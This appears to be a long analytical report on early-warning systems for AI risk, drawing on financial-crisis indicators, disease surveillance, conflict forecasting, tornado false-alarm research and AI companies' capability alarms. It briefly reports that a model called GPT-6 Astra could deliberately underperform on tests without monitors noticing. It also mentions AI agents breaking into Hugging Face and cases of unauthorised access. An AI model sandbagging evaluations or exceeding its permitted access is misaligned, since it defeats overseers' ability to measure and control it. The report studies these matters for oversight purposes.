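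Under the EU AI Act, a panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a *qualified alert* if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission may then evaluate the model, but it doesn't have to.

These powers are the strongest in the table, but they mainly cover models that companies place on the European market. A model that an American company uses only for its own research can fall outside them. California's law covers internal use but relies on the developer's own assessment of the risk.

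### International bodies and the problem of speed

Thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD back the International AI Safety Report. The first edition came out in January 2025, and within the year the report's leaders judged that yearly editions were too slow. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, introduced the first interim "Key Update". The article reported that since the start of 2025 the best scores had risen from about 5% to 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, and from about 10% to 25% on FrontierMath.

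If a capability doubles every 4.7 months, it grows nearly sixfold between yearly editions of a report, and six months after publication the report's figures are too low by a factor of 2.4. Interim updates shorten this delay but can't remove it, because researchers first have to publish the evidence and governments have to review the text. Such a report is still useful for establishing what many governments accept as fact, but it is a poor source of warnings needed within weeks.

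The UN's 40-member scientific panel, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa, published a preliminary report in July 2026 and plans a fuller one in 2027. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, so agreement between the two reports is not independent confirmation. The Indian Express reports that the panel called institutions for independent assessment "embryonic". The panel also found that 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters was in the United States. The newspaper presents this figure as the American share of global capacity too, a stronger claim because the list leaves out secret sites and most small clusters.

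The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor finds incidents quickly because it uses software to search news stories. But it misses incidents that journalists never hear about, and its totals rise when news coverage of AI increases. It is useful for finding cases but risky to use as a measure of how often AI causes harm.

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to open a channel for AI incidents and to hold regular talks, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Such a channel could prevent one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. Each government can share only what it knows, so weak domestic reporting would limit the channel's usefulness.

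### Confidential reporting or public disclosure

Companies hold the best evidence of how far AI has automated their research, and they have reasons to keep it private. Mogensen and Stockton describe two ways, discussed by Ajeya Cotra, to share it without making it fully public.

Companies could send their figures to an outside organisation that publishes only an industry average. Cotra doubts that this would keep anyone anonymous, because there are so few companies. If the average share of AI-led research at three companies is 40%, and two of them have already published figures of 26% and 50%, the third must be at 44%.

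Another option is confidential reporting to a government agency, much as banks report to a central bank. Cotra sees the appeal but prefers public disclosure, because researchers are still working out which indicators matter and interpreting them takes open scientific debate. A small agency without enough technical staff might interpret the evidence too slowly, and the public might not believe its warnings. She asks how governments could have won support for measures against COVID-19 if they alone had seen the data.

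The best argument for confidentiality is that it lets outside evaluators see more evidence. METR could examine sensitive evidence inside Anthropic for the report it published in November because the company could remove that evidence from the public version. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that the stated reason for the redactions was that the evidence might help competitors. If METR had insisted on publishing everything, it would probably have seen less. Published figures also serve as advertising. The METR report came out about two weeks before Anthropic's planned stock-market listing, when reports of accelerating progress could help the share price. An agency with legal powers could instead require every company to provide the same figures, using a common definition, whether or not they were flattering.

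This reply depends on a capable agency that is free to speak. The American testing centre has no permanent leader and no current publication record, so outsiders can't tell whether it would notice a danger or be allowed to announce one. Britain's institute is in a better position, but it published its November letter because the prime minister asked it to. Agencies also compete with companies for the same few experts. Contributors to *Trust but Verify* have since moved to California's emergency office, Anthropic and OpenAI.

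Monitoring bodies can publish their conclusions while keeping the evidence confidential. The British institute withholds its most dangerous tasks but publishes its doubling times, methods and margins of error, so readers can compare them with those of Lyptus, which ran its own tests with ten security professionals. Outsiders cannot run a similar check on the METR report, so its readers have to trust METR, which Salvaggio describes as having close ties to the industry it monitors.

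A law could specify in advance which figures an agency must publish and when, so that neither companies nor ministers could withhold unwelcome ones. California's law does this for incidents, but only once a year and in anonymised form, so an incident reported in January could be missing from the public count until the following year.

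## Early-warning systems in finance, public health and conflict prevention

Economists, epidemiologists and conflict researchers have an advantage over organizations that monitor AI. The events they warn about have happened dozens or hundreds of times, so they can count how often their warnings were correct.

### Currency crises and the signals approach

In a currency crisis, a country's money quickly loses much of its value, or its central bank uses up much of its foreign currency trying to prevent this. Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1998), in *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*, proposed watching a set of monthly statistics, each with its own alarm threshold. Edison (2000), in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, repeated the exercise at the Federal Reserve. The method has five steps:

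1. *Define a crisis.* Researchers add the percentage fall in the currency to the percentage fall in the central bank's reserves, weighted so that neither dominates. A month is a crisis if this index is far above the country's average, by three standard deviations in the original work and 2.5 in Edison's.
2. *Set a window.* An alarm is right if a crisis follows within 24 months.
3. *Pick a possible threshold for each indicator*, such as the worst 10% of months in each country's record. The percentage is the same for every country, but the value differs. A 6.5% annual fall in exports was the alarm level for Mexico, against 4.5% for Thailand.
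4. *Count the months.* A is the number of months with an alarm that a crisis followed, B those with a false alarm, C those with no alarm before a crisis, and D the correct silences.
5. *Compare thresholds* and keep the one with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio.

Noise-to-signal ratio = [B / (B + D)] / [A / (A + C)]

The noise-to-signal ratio is the false-alarm rate divided by the hit rate. It is the inverse of the likelihood ratio, so lower is better. Suppose a country has 300 months of data and four crises, and the 24-month windows before them cover 96 months. An alarm set to sound in the worst 10% of months sounds 30 times, and 18 of these fall inside a window. The false-alarm rate is 12/204, or 5.9%, the hit rate is 18/96, or 18.8%, and the ratio is 0.31. An alarm raises the probability of a crisis within 24 months from 32% to 60%. The hit rate is low partly because an alarm that sounds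 30 times can cover at most 30 of the 96 months.

Reinhart, Goldstein and Kaminsky (2000), in *Early Warning System*, scored indicators against 87 currency crises and 29 banking crises in 25 countries. These are some of their results:

| Indicator | Noise-to-signal, currency crises | Currency crises called | Chance of a currency crisis after an alarm | Noise-to-signal, banking crises | Chance of a banking crisis after an alarm |
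|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real exchange rate (adjusted for prices) | 0.22 | 58% | 62% | 0.35 | 24% |
| Stock prices | 0.46 | 66% | 48% | 0.46 | 23% |
| Exports | 0.51 | 80% | 42% | 0.68 | 14% |
| Gap between domestic and foreign interest rates | 1.00 | 86% | 26% | 0.73 | 16% |
| Bank deposits | 1.32 | 43% | 22% | 0.73 | 13% |

The share of crises "called" is misleading because a crisis counts as called if there was even one alarm in the 24 months before it. An alarm that sounded at random in 10% of months would call 92% of crises (1 − 0.9²⁴ ≈ 0.92). The interest-rate gap called 86% of currency crises, even though its noise-to-signal ratio of 1.00 means its alarms carried no information.

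The real exchange rate was the best monthly indicator for both currency and banking crises, but its alarms were much more reliable for currency crises. This is mostly because currency crises were more common. They followed about 27% of months in the data, compared with about 10% for banking crises. Banking crises are also harder to date because, as Reinhart and colleagues note, somebody has to judge when distress among banks has become a crisis.

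The scores depend on choices that look minor. Edison used the same 20 countries, years and data source as Kaminsky and colleagues, but found 70 crises where they found 72. In the original study, 13 of the 14 indicators gave at least one signal before half or more of the crises, compared with only seven in Edison's. She suggested that data revisions and different handling of missing months were partly responsible. The two studies still agreed on the three best indicators.

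The best test of an early-warning system is whether it predicts new crises, and the results were mixed. Edison found that her system would have identified weaknesses in Asian economies months before the July 1997 crisis. But it often missed crises or predicted ones that didn't happen, so she recommended using it to decide which countries to examine more closely.

*On the Evaluation of Early Warning Models for Financial Crises* partly attributes frequent failures of this kind to researchers choosing their indicators after the crisis they were trying to explain. Short-term foreign debt, which became a popular indicator after 1997, shows how this can happen. Reinhart and colleagues list ten countries' short-term debt in mid-1997 and observe that the five whose debt exceeded their reserves had all suffered financial turmoil in recent years. One of the five was Mexico, but its crisis had begun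 in December 1994, before the debt was measured. In Edison's data, growth in the ratio of short-term debt to reserves gave a signal before 11 of 12 crises, but she had figures for only nine countries and none from before 1986.

### The credit gap

Basel III, the international agreement on bank regulation, lets regulators make banks build up extra capital during a boom to absorb losses in the bust. Its guide for when to do this is the *credit-to-GDP gap*. Drehmann (2014), in *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, defines this as the difference between a country's ratio of credit to GDP and the ratio's long-term trend. If households and firms owe 150% of GDP and the trend is 144%, the gap is 6 points. Under the Basel guidelines, the extra requirement starts when the gap reaches 2 points and rises steadily to 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets at 10 points. A gap of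 6 points therefore implies 1.25%, though regulators are also expected to use their judgement.

The gap has passed a harder test than most indicators of currency crises. The economists Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe first documented its usefulness in 2002 and 2004, and later studies confirmed it over a period that includes the global crisis of 2007–08, which happened after the gap was proposed. Drehmann and Juselius (2013), in *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crisis*, found that the gap and the debt service ratio, which is the share of income that borrowers spend on interest and repayments, consistently outperformed other measures. Giese, Andersen and colleagues found that the gap had given advance signals of past British banking crises, but warned that this did not guarantee future success. One weakness is that a long boom raises the trend, so after a bust the ratio can stay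 below it for years, keeping the gap negative even if risky lending has resumed.

*Improving EWIs for banking crises* (Drehmann and Juselius, 2012) lists three requirements for an indicator that regulators can use: it should be precise, arrive at the right time and give stable signals. Banks normally get up to a year to raise extra capital, so a signal six months before a crisis is too late, while one that arrives ten years early imposes unnecessary costs. Stability matters because regulators will probably wait before acting on an alarm that switches on and off every quarter.

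They also questioned how the signals approach picks thresholds. Suppose, for example, that the credit gap was 12, 7 and 3 points before three crises, and 9, 4, 2, 1 and 0 points in five quiet periods.

| Alarm sounds above | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Noise-to-signal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 1 of 3 | 0 of 5 | 0 |
| 5 points | 2 of 3 | 1 of 5 | 0.3 |
| 2.5 points | 3 of 3 | 2 of 5 | 0.4 |

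Minimising the ratio selects a threshold of 10 points, which misses two out of three crises. Something similar may have happened in Edison's study, where most indicators did best at 10%, the strictest threshold she tried.

Analysts can also judge the indicator at all thresholds at once. A *receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve* plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves from strict to lax. The area under it is 1 for a perfect indicator and 0.5 for a worthless one, which the Bank for International Settlements' *Evaluating EWIs* (2018) compares to a coin toss. The area also equals the chance that a randomly chosen pre-crisis reading is higher than a randomly chosen quiet one. Here the pre-crisis reading is higher in 12 of the 15 pairs, so the area is 0.8. The area measures how well an indicator separates the two kinds of period, but it doesn't determine which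 threshold to use, since that depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

### Outbreaks and Google Flu Trends

Health agencies need a baseline that allows for the seasons, because the same number of flu cases may be normal in January and alarming in July. A simple method compares this week's count with counts from the same time of year in earlier years. A common threshold is two standard deviations above the average, so if salmonella reports at this time of year have averaged 20 a week with a standard deviation of 5, the threshold is 30. Analysts have to exclude past outbreaks or give them less weight, because otherwise one bad summer would raise the threshold for years.

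Case counts cross a threshold of two standard deviations by chance in roughly 2.5% of ordinary weeks. An agency that tracks 200 combinations of disease and region would get about five false alarms a week, so a person normally reviews each alarm before the agency acts.

Official flu counts arrive late because patients must first see a doctor, who must then report the case. In 2008 Google launched Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels from people's searches. According to *Mistaken Analysis* (Lazer, 2014), the company claimed it could be weeks ahead of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In February 2013 the journal *Nature* reported that Google's estimate of the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness was more than double the CDC's.

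Lazer and Kennedy (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, found that Google Flu Trends had made repeated errors. It missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which came outside the normal flu season, and its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. A simple projection from three-week-old CDC data was more accurate.

They identified two main causes. First, Google had searched millions of terms for those that matched a few flu seasons, and many terms match by coincidence. Searches about high-school basketball rose and fell with flu because both happen in winter, so the engineers had to remove them by hand. Second, Google assumed that the relationship between searches and flu would stay constant, even though its own search engine was changing. If the engine suggests flu-related searches to more people, the number of searches rises even if no more people are ill.

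The errors were also easy to correct. Combining Google's estimates with the older CDC data and recalibrating them regularly gave better results than either source alone. This was possible because the CDC kept publishing real counts, so errors could be found within weeks.

Flu Trends estimated the level of a known disease, while open-source monitoring quickly detected a new one in December 2019. HealthMap, software from Boston Children's Hospital that scans online news, produced an alert about unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan on 30 December. ProMED, a mailing list edited by disease specialists, sent a more detailed notice within the hour. BlueDot, a Canadian company, alerted its customers the next day, when Wuhan's health commission made a public announcement. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency a month later.

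The alerts came before the official declaration, but the first known patients had fallen ill weeks earlier, and the software could find the outbreak only once people in Wuhan had begun to write about it. HealthMap rated the alert's seriousness at only three out of five. That was reasonable on the evidence, because clusters of unexplained pneumonia appear regularly and hardly any become pandemics. Open sources quickly showed that something was happening, but judging how much it mattered required evidence about how the disease spread.

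### Predicting civil wars

The CIA funded the Political Instability Task Force, a group of academics who built a model to predict civil wars, collapses of democracy and similar upheavals two years ahead. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, Goldstone, Bates and colleagues borrowed a method from research on rare diseases. They compared 117 countries on the way to instability with 351 stable ones from the same regions and years, and looked for the differences that best distinguished the two groups.

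They tested dozens of variables and kept four: regime type, infant mortality, armed conflict in at least four neighbouring states, and official discrimination against a minority. Regime type was the strongest predictor. The odds of instability were more than 30 times as high in partial democracies with bitterly polarised factions as in full autocracies. More complicated methods, including neural networks, were not substantially better.

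In their main test, Goldstone and colleagues ranked the world's stable countries by risk each year from 1995 to 2004, using coefficients estimated only from earlier data. They counted each country in the riskiest fifth as an alarm.

| | Instability began | Country stayed stable |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest fifth | 18 | 233 |
| Other countries | 3 | 992 |

The instability alarms have a hit rate of 86% and a false-alarm rate of 19%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4.5, the same as for the real exchange rate in the table of currency crises. But an exchange-rate alarm meant a 62% chance of a crisis, while 7% of the instability alarms came before instability, because instability began in only 1.7% of the country-years tested.

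Some of the 233 false alarms were correct but early. Almost half of the countries that entered the riskiest tenth were estimated to become unstable within five years, and nearly 70% within ten. But the test was easier than it looks, because the researchers had chosen the four variables using data that included most of these onsets. Only four of the 21 onsets were missing from that data, and the model flagged three of them.

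The model covered only new instability, since the researchers left out countries that were already unstable. The Violence Early-Warning System (ViEWS) covers both new and ongoing violence. According to *ViEWS* (2019), it began with monthly forecasts for Africa, up to 36 months ahead, of conflicts involving governments, conflicts between other armed groups, and attacks on civilians. *VIEWS*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), describes the current version, which predicts the number of deaths in conflicts that involve a state.

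Continuing conflict is much easier to predict than new conflict. If 15 of 50 countries are at war, and over the next month one war ends and another begins, a forecaster who predicts no change is right about 48 countries, with a hit rate of 14 out of 15 and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 35. That forecast beats the Task Force's model on both measures, even though it predicts no new wars.

Current fighting is a strong indicator of fighting next month because the armed groups, weapons and grievances that produced it are still there. Before a war starts, researchers have to rely on conditions such as poverty and regime type, which change slowly and so are more useful for predicting where a war might start than when. A model can therefore score well overall but fail on the cases where warning would be most useful. Hegre (2020) reports changes to the ViEWS forecasting system that were meant to improve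 its forecasts of new conflicts. The revised system still predicted almost constant conflict in Nigeria, Somalia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which people working there would already have expected.

### What carries over to AI

The full automation of AI research has never happened, so nobody can calculate a hit rate for it, but the false-alarm rate is easier to estimate. Researchers could apply a proposed trigger to the years from 2019 to 2024 and count how often it would have gone off. A trigger that would have gone off every year is a poor one. They would first have to set a time limit for the event to follow an alarm, as Kaminsky and colleagues did, because an alarm from late 2025 could still turn out to be right.

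AI also lacks settled definitions of the events a warning system should predict. A formula defines currency crises, yet two careful studies still reached different counts of them. Loss of control has no agreed definition, so two groups could disagree about whether the same alarm was correct.

Relationships between measures also change quickly, as they did for Google Flu Trends and as the link between training compute and ability did before GPT-5. Frequent recalibration can help, but it requires a later, more reliable measurement to check against, such as the CDC's counts. No such measurement exists for the share of research that AI systems do inside companies.

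AI does have a lot of data on capabilities, which researchers could use to score warnings of smaller events. They might define an event as the best score on a benchmark passing 50% for the first time, and an alarm as the score passing 10%. With 30 benchmarks over 12 quarters, they would have up to 360 observations, enough to estimate a hit rate, a false-alarm rate and a typical lead time. The effective sample would be smaller, since a single new model can raise scores on most of the benchmarks at once. The test would also have to separate trends from surprises, as conflict researchers do. It is fairly easy to predict that a rising score will keep rising, or that fighting in Somalia will continue next month. Surprises are harder to predict, as the British AI Security Institute found when models solved its Zero Energy range.

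Security incidents could eventually provide a second set of events. The six cases of unauthorised access that Anthropic found are too few to score anything reliably, but several companies' combined records might be enough to show which behaviours in a run tend to precede a break-in.

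## Where to set the alarm: false alarms, misses and warning fatigue

Choosing a point on an ROC curve means weighing the harm from false alarms against the harm from misses, which can be done with a simple rule.

### The cost rule

Suppose a false alarm costs F, a missed event costs M, and a correct decision costs nothing extra. If the event has probability *p*, raising the alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and staying silent has an expected cost of p × M. Raising the alarm is cheaper when

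p > F / (F + M)

If a miss does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the alarm is worth raising whenever the probability of the event is above 10%. The threshold rises to 50% if the two errors are equally harmful.

The rule can also be stated as the strength of evidence that justifies an alarm. If p₀ is the probability before the evidence arrives, the likelihood ratio L has to satisfy

L > (F / M) × (1 − p₀) / p₀

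If an event has a 2% chance and a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, L has to exceed 49/9, or about 5.4. If the chance is 20%, L only has to exceed 0.44, so the alarm should sound unless the evidence points fairly clearly against the event.

The rule assumes that both costs can be put on one scale, which is hard when one is lost revenue and the other is lost lives. It also assumes that the probability is roughly right. M covers only the harm that a response would prevent, so if a response would prevent only half the harm, M halves and the threshold in the example rises from 10% to 18%. Finally, the rule assumes that the person deciding cares about both costs. A company that pays for its own false alarms, while the public suffers most of the harm from its misses, will tend to set the threshold too high.

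The rule also treats each alarm as a separate decision, assuming that a false alarm today has no effect on how people respond tomorrow. Critics of frequent warnings dispute this assumption more than any other.

### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Suppose a dangerous event has a 2% chance of happening in any quarter, and an alarm has an 80% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate. In 1,000 quarters there would be 20 events, and the alarm would catch 16 of them. It would also sound in 98 of the 980 quarters without an event. Only 16 of the 114 alarms, or 14%, would be real.

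Such an alarm can still be worth having, because 14% is above the 10% threshold in the first example. But it would be hard to defend in practice, because real events would come about once every 12 years and false alarms about once every two and a half. The people in charge would probably see several false alarms before the first real one.

A second test with the same accuracy helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first test's.

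| When the alarm sounds | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The single test is positive | 80% | 10% | 14% |
| Both tests are positive | 64% | 1% | 57% |
| Either test is positive | 96% | 19% | 9% |

Requiring both tests to be positive makes an alarm four times as likely to be correct, but raises the share of events missed from 20% to 36%. To save money, organisations can run a cheap test every quarter and an expensive one only after a positive result, which would happen in about 11% of quarters.

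If the second test repeated half of the first one's false alarms, only 21% of the alarms raised by both tests would be real. Two hacking benchmarks are likely to share false alarms, so a better second test would be to have a team of experts try to break into a real system with the model's help.

### Do people stop listening?

Suppose each false alarm causes a tenth of the audience to ignore the next real one. If a miss does 9 units of harm and a false alarm does 1, the lost attention adds 0.9 units to the harm of a false alarm. The threshold for raising an alarm then rises from 10% to 17%, and the alarm that is right 14% of the time is no longer worth raising. Where to set the alarm can therefore depend on the size of this "cry wolf" effect.

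Most of the evidence comes from American tornado warnings. About 75% of these are false alarms, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019). This figure is the *false-alarm ratio*, the share of warnings that aren't followed by an event. In the example above, the ratio is 86%, although the false-alarm rate is only 10%. A ratio of 75% doesn't show that forecasters warn too often, because failing to warn of a tornado can do far more harm than sending people to shelter unnecessarily.

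*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from 1986 to 2004 across parts of the United States with different false-alarm ratios. Holding other factors constant, it found that an increase of one standard deviation in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12–29% and injuries by 14–32%. This is a large effect, but the study did not measure whether people had ignored warnings. Regions with many false alarms may also differ in ways that the regression missed.

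Within a month of each storm, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people what they had done. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have taken any protective action. The coefficient implies that a ratio ten points higher reduced the odds of acting by about 18%. But the actual ratio in a county did not predict how frequent people thought false alarms were. About 65% rated their frequency at 1 or 2 out of 10, although the official ratio was above 50% in most areas. It is hard to see how people could grow tired of false alarms they hadn't noticed. Trainor and colleagues urge caution about their result.

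In four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) found that neither the actual false alarm ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. People who believed false alarms were more common were more likely to act. Trainor and colleagues list earlier studies of hurricanes, floods and tornadoes that also found false alarms had little or no effect.

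Experiments can separate the effect of false alarms from other differences between places. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, had students decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000, and an untreated freeze cost $5,000. A false alarm wasted $1,000, while a miss cost $4,000 more than salting would have, so the cost rule gives a threshold of 20%. A computer advised students when to salt, using different probability thresholds for different groups. The table shows the total cost of always following the advice, and the average trust rating on a scale from 1 to 6.

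| Advice to salt begins at | Warnings | False alarms | Freezes caught, of 18 | Total cost | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 18 | $56,000 | 2.33 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 16 | $55,000 | 2.63 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 12 | $60,000 | 2.74 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 7 | $70,000 | 2.76 |

The 20% threshold was cheapest, as the rule predicts. Warning at 10% cost only $1,000 more, while waiting until 40% cost $15,000 more. The students did not always follow the advice, however. Those who received the most false alarms trusted the advice least and made the worst decisions. Those who received the fewest trusted it most but followed it less than the two middle groups did, perhaps because it had missed so many freezes.

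LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) report in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* that slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference to people's decisions or compliance with advice. This was a weak test because the false-alarm ratio fell only from 64% to 60%. Adding the probability of freezing to the advice improved decisions and made people more likely to follow the advice.

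The studies suggest that very frequent false alarms do some damage, but how much is uncertain, and modest cuts in false alarms may not help. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that American forecasters raised their threshold for warnings, accepting more misses and shorter notice. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms has merit, but his 2009 study with Sutter found that false alarms and lead times had about equally large effects on casualties, which suggests that trading one for the other would save few lives.

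### Alert thresholds and safety margins

AI companies publish safety frameworks that describe dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each would require. An *alert threshold* is a test result, below the dangerous level, at which the company has to look more closely or strengthen its safeguards. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) recommend setting thresholds in pairs, so that if a measure of risk reaches one level, a measure of the safeguards has to reach another. They also recommend safety margins because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly.

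How wide the margin should be depends on how fast scores rise and how long the company needs to respond. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it succeeds at 80% of a set of hacking tasks, and scores rise by 10 points a quarter. The company tests its models every quarter, needs two quarters to prepare safeguards, and thinks its tests may understate ability by 5 points. The alert threshold should then be

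80 − 10 × (1 + 2) − 5 = 45%

A company that sets it at 70% because that is "below the dangerous level" would have an alarm that sounds too late.

The allowance for understated ability may have to grow. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without the monitors noticing. OpenAI found this only when testers instructed the model to evade monitoring, and it found Astra generally better behaved than its predecessor. But if models did this unprompted, the hit rate of every capability test would fall.

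Few frameworks give outsiders enough information to check whether a threshold is reasonable. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Without knowing how much risk a company would accept, outsiders can't tell how it weighs false alarms against misses, or notice if that weighting changes.

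Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses a stricter kind of margin. Under the version in force in 2025, Anthropic had to apply stronger protections if a model reached a capability threshold or if the company had not shown that the model was "sufficiently far below" it. A lack of evidence was therefore enough to trigger the alarm. The rule implies that a miss would be many times worse than a false alarm.

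### Were the companies' alarms right?

The best-known early alarm predates these frameworks. In February 2019 OpenAI described GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a much smaller version because it feared people would use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Some researchers accused the company of exaggerating the danger for publicity.

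The staged release probably doesn't explain why so little went wrong, since two researchers from Brown University had published their own replica in August. For GPT-2 itself, the warning looks like a false alarm. OpenAI was right about the kind of harm to expect, but it came with later and much better models. Raising the alarm may still have been reasonable. Researchers waited nine months for a model, and if that did little harm compared with a wave of automated deception, even a low probability of such a wave justified the delay.

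In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which aim to prevent theft of the model and its use to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had begun preparing them even though its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need them. Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 needed them, and said it might remove them if further tests showed that it didn't.

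In a comment on the essay *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a reader asked how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one that Anthropic treats as if it had. Both get the same protections, but only the statement that a model has reached ASL-3 is a claim about the model that could turn out to be false.

OpenAI made a similar decision about biology. In June 2025 it announced that its models were approaching the "High" level of its Preparedness Framework. The next month it treated ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm.

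The cyber alarm of 2026 is the easiest to score. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached "Critical", the level above High. On 18 August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) referred to preliminary evidence that Astra might have. On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra had reached that level.

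A model is Critical if, without human guidance, it can either find unknown flaws and build working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems" or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the material in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws in the JavaScript engine V8 that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test and found two unknown flaws while taking it. Working with experts, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

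This is strong evidence of skill, but a browser and an operating system are not "many" critical systems. The Zero Energy results that Britain's AI Security Institute published in December are more relevant to the second condition. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models, given only an objective, formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools to reach it. But the network was small and had no cloud services, and the testers had switched off some of Windows' built-in protections.

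Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks by themselves. According to Infosecurity Magazine, he also thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

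Some evidence also counts against the Critical designation. Atom Heart Magazine's *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber* reports on the system card for a variant of Astra made for security work, which OpenAI also rates Critical. The variant passed 90 of 288 challenges on one benchmark, but it could not defeat the fully hardened targets and solved none of the 15 hardest cases. Whether Astra merits the rating therefore depends partly on what counts as "hardened".

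| Alarm | What would settle it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 might enable mass deception (February 2019) | Records of misuse after release | False alarm for that model |
| Claude Opus 4 might need ASL-3 protections (May 2025) | Trials of how much it helps people without expert training | Unresolved |
| ChatGPT agent might be High in biology (July 2025) | The same kind of trial | Unresolved |
| Astra might be Critical in hacking (August 2026) | Attacks on a wide range of hardened systems | Probably a hit, though OpenAI set the test and graded it |

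These verdicts concern what the models could do. It is probably impossible to know whether the alarms prevented a disaster, because a warning that works can look like a false alarm. A statement that a company "cannot rule out" a capability is also hard to prove wrong, because it describes the company's evidence and can be true even if the model turns out to be harmless. OpenAI made its statement testable by reaching a conclusion 25 days later.

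The companies' alarms can also miss dangers. In July 2026, before OpenAI had rated any model Critical, its agents broke into Hugging Face. The threshold wasn't necessarily too high, since OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the break-in. But an alarm based only on what a model can do won't detect a company running a less capable model without adequate monitoring.

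### Early warning and credibility

The best argument for sounding the alarm early is that precautions take time, and companies learn how to run them by using them. Anthropic's protections included more than 100 security controls and software that screens conversations for weapons-related requests, and the company wanted to develop and test these protections before it needed them. It could also reverse its decision to apply them later, which makes a false alarm less harmful.

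Rapid progress strengthens the argument. If the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as the British institute estimated in February, an alarm raised at half the dangerous length comes less than five months early, and defenders can use that time. Haigh noted that models anyone can download lag the most advanced ones by four to six months, and he expects such models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. Once they do, OpenAI's restrictions on Astra will no longer keep those abilities from attackers.

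Without a time limit, anyone can excuse a false alarm by saying the warning was just early. A long wait may also weaken a warning. Black and Ashley (2011) describe evidence that tornado warnings reduced deaths most when they came 10 to 15 minutes ahead. Longer notice was associated with more deaths than no warning, possibly because people decided the warning was false when no tornado appeared.

Companies also have a credibility problem that weather forecasters don't, because calling a model dangerous advertises its power. Sceptics still bring up GPT-2 when a company announces that a model is too risky to release. An announcement is more believable if the company gives something up, as when OpenAI restricted Astra's hacking abilities and accepted that its safeguards would block some legitimate work. But even then, if every new flagship is rated Critical, the label can't help anyone tell which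 models are more dangerous.

How people react to a false alarm may also depend on whether they think the warning was reasonable. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, about 35% described a warning given without good cause, and others described a justified warning that turned out to be wrong. Companies that publish the evidence for an alarm make it easier to tell which kind it was.

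They could also publish a probability, as LeClerc and Joslyn's results suggest. "We cannot rule out" could mean 2% or 60%. Suppose OpenAI had instead announced on 7 August that it saw a 30% chance that Astra was Critical and would decide by 1 September. A hospital with a 10% threshold would have started patching its systems at once, while a small shop with a 50% threshold could have waited. After a few dozen such announcements, anyone could check whether the events OpenAI rated at 30% happened about 30% of the time.

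## Why warnings are clear only afterwards, and what preceded past AI breakthroughs

A company reviewing its past warnings already knows what happened next, which makes it hard to judge them fairly. After almost any surprise, investigators find documents that seem to have predicted it, and readers conclude that people at the time were careless. Historians and psychologists have studied why this conclusion is usually too harsh. Their work matters for AI because past breakthroughs are the best evidence about which indicators to watch, but we study them knowing how they turned out.

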